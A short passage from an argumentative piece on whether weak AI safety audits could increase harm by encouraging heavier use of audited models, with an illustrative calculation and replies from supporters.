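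The most troubling objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because people take more risks when they feel safe. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that audits catch a fifth of the dangerous ones, which are never released, and that harm rises in proportion to use. A clean report then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only about 8%. If people responded by using audited models 25% more, the extra use would cancel out the benefit. If use doubled, total harm would rise by 60%.

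Supporters can reply that the audit might also make developers more careful, and that people will use AI heavily with or without an audit. Both could well be true, and if so, even a weak audit would help. But nobody has measured how much people's behaviour changes after a clean AI audit, and the one-in-five detection rate is only an illustration.
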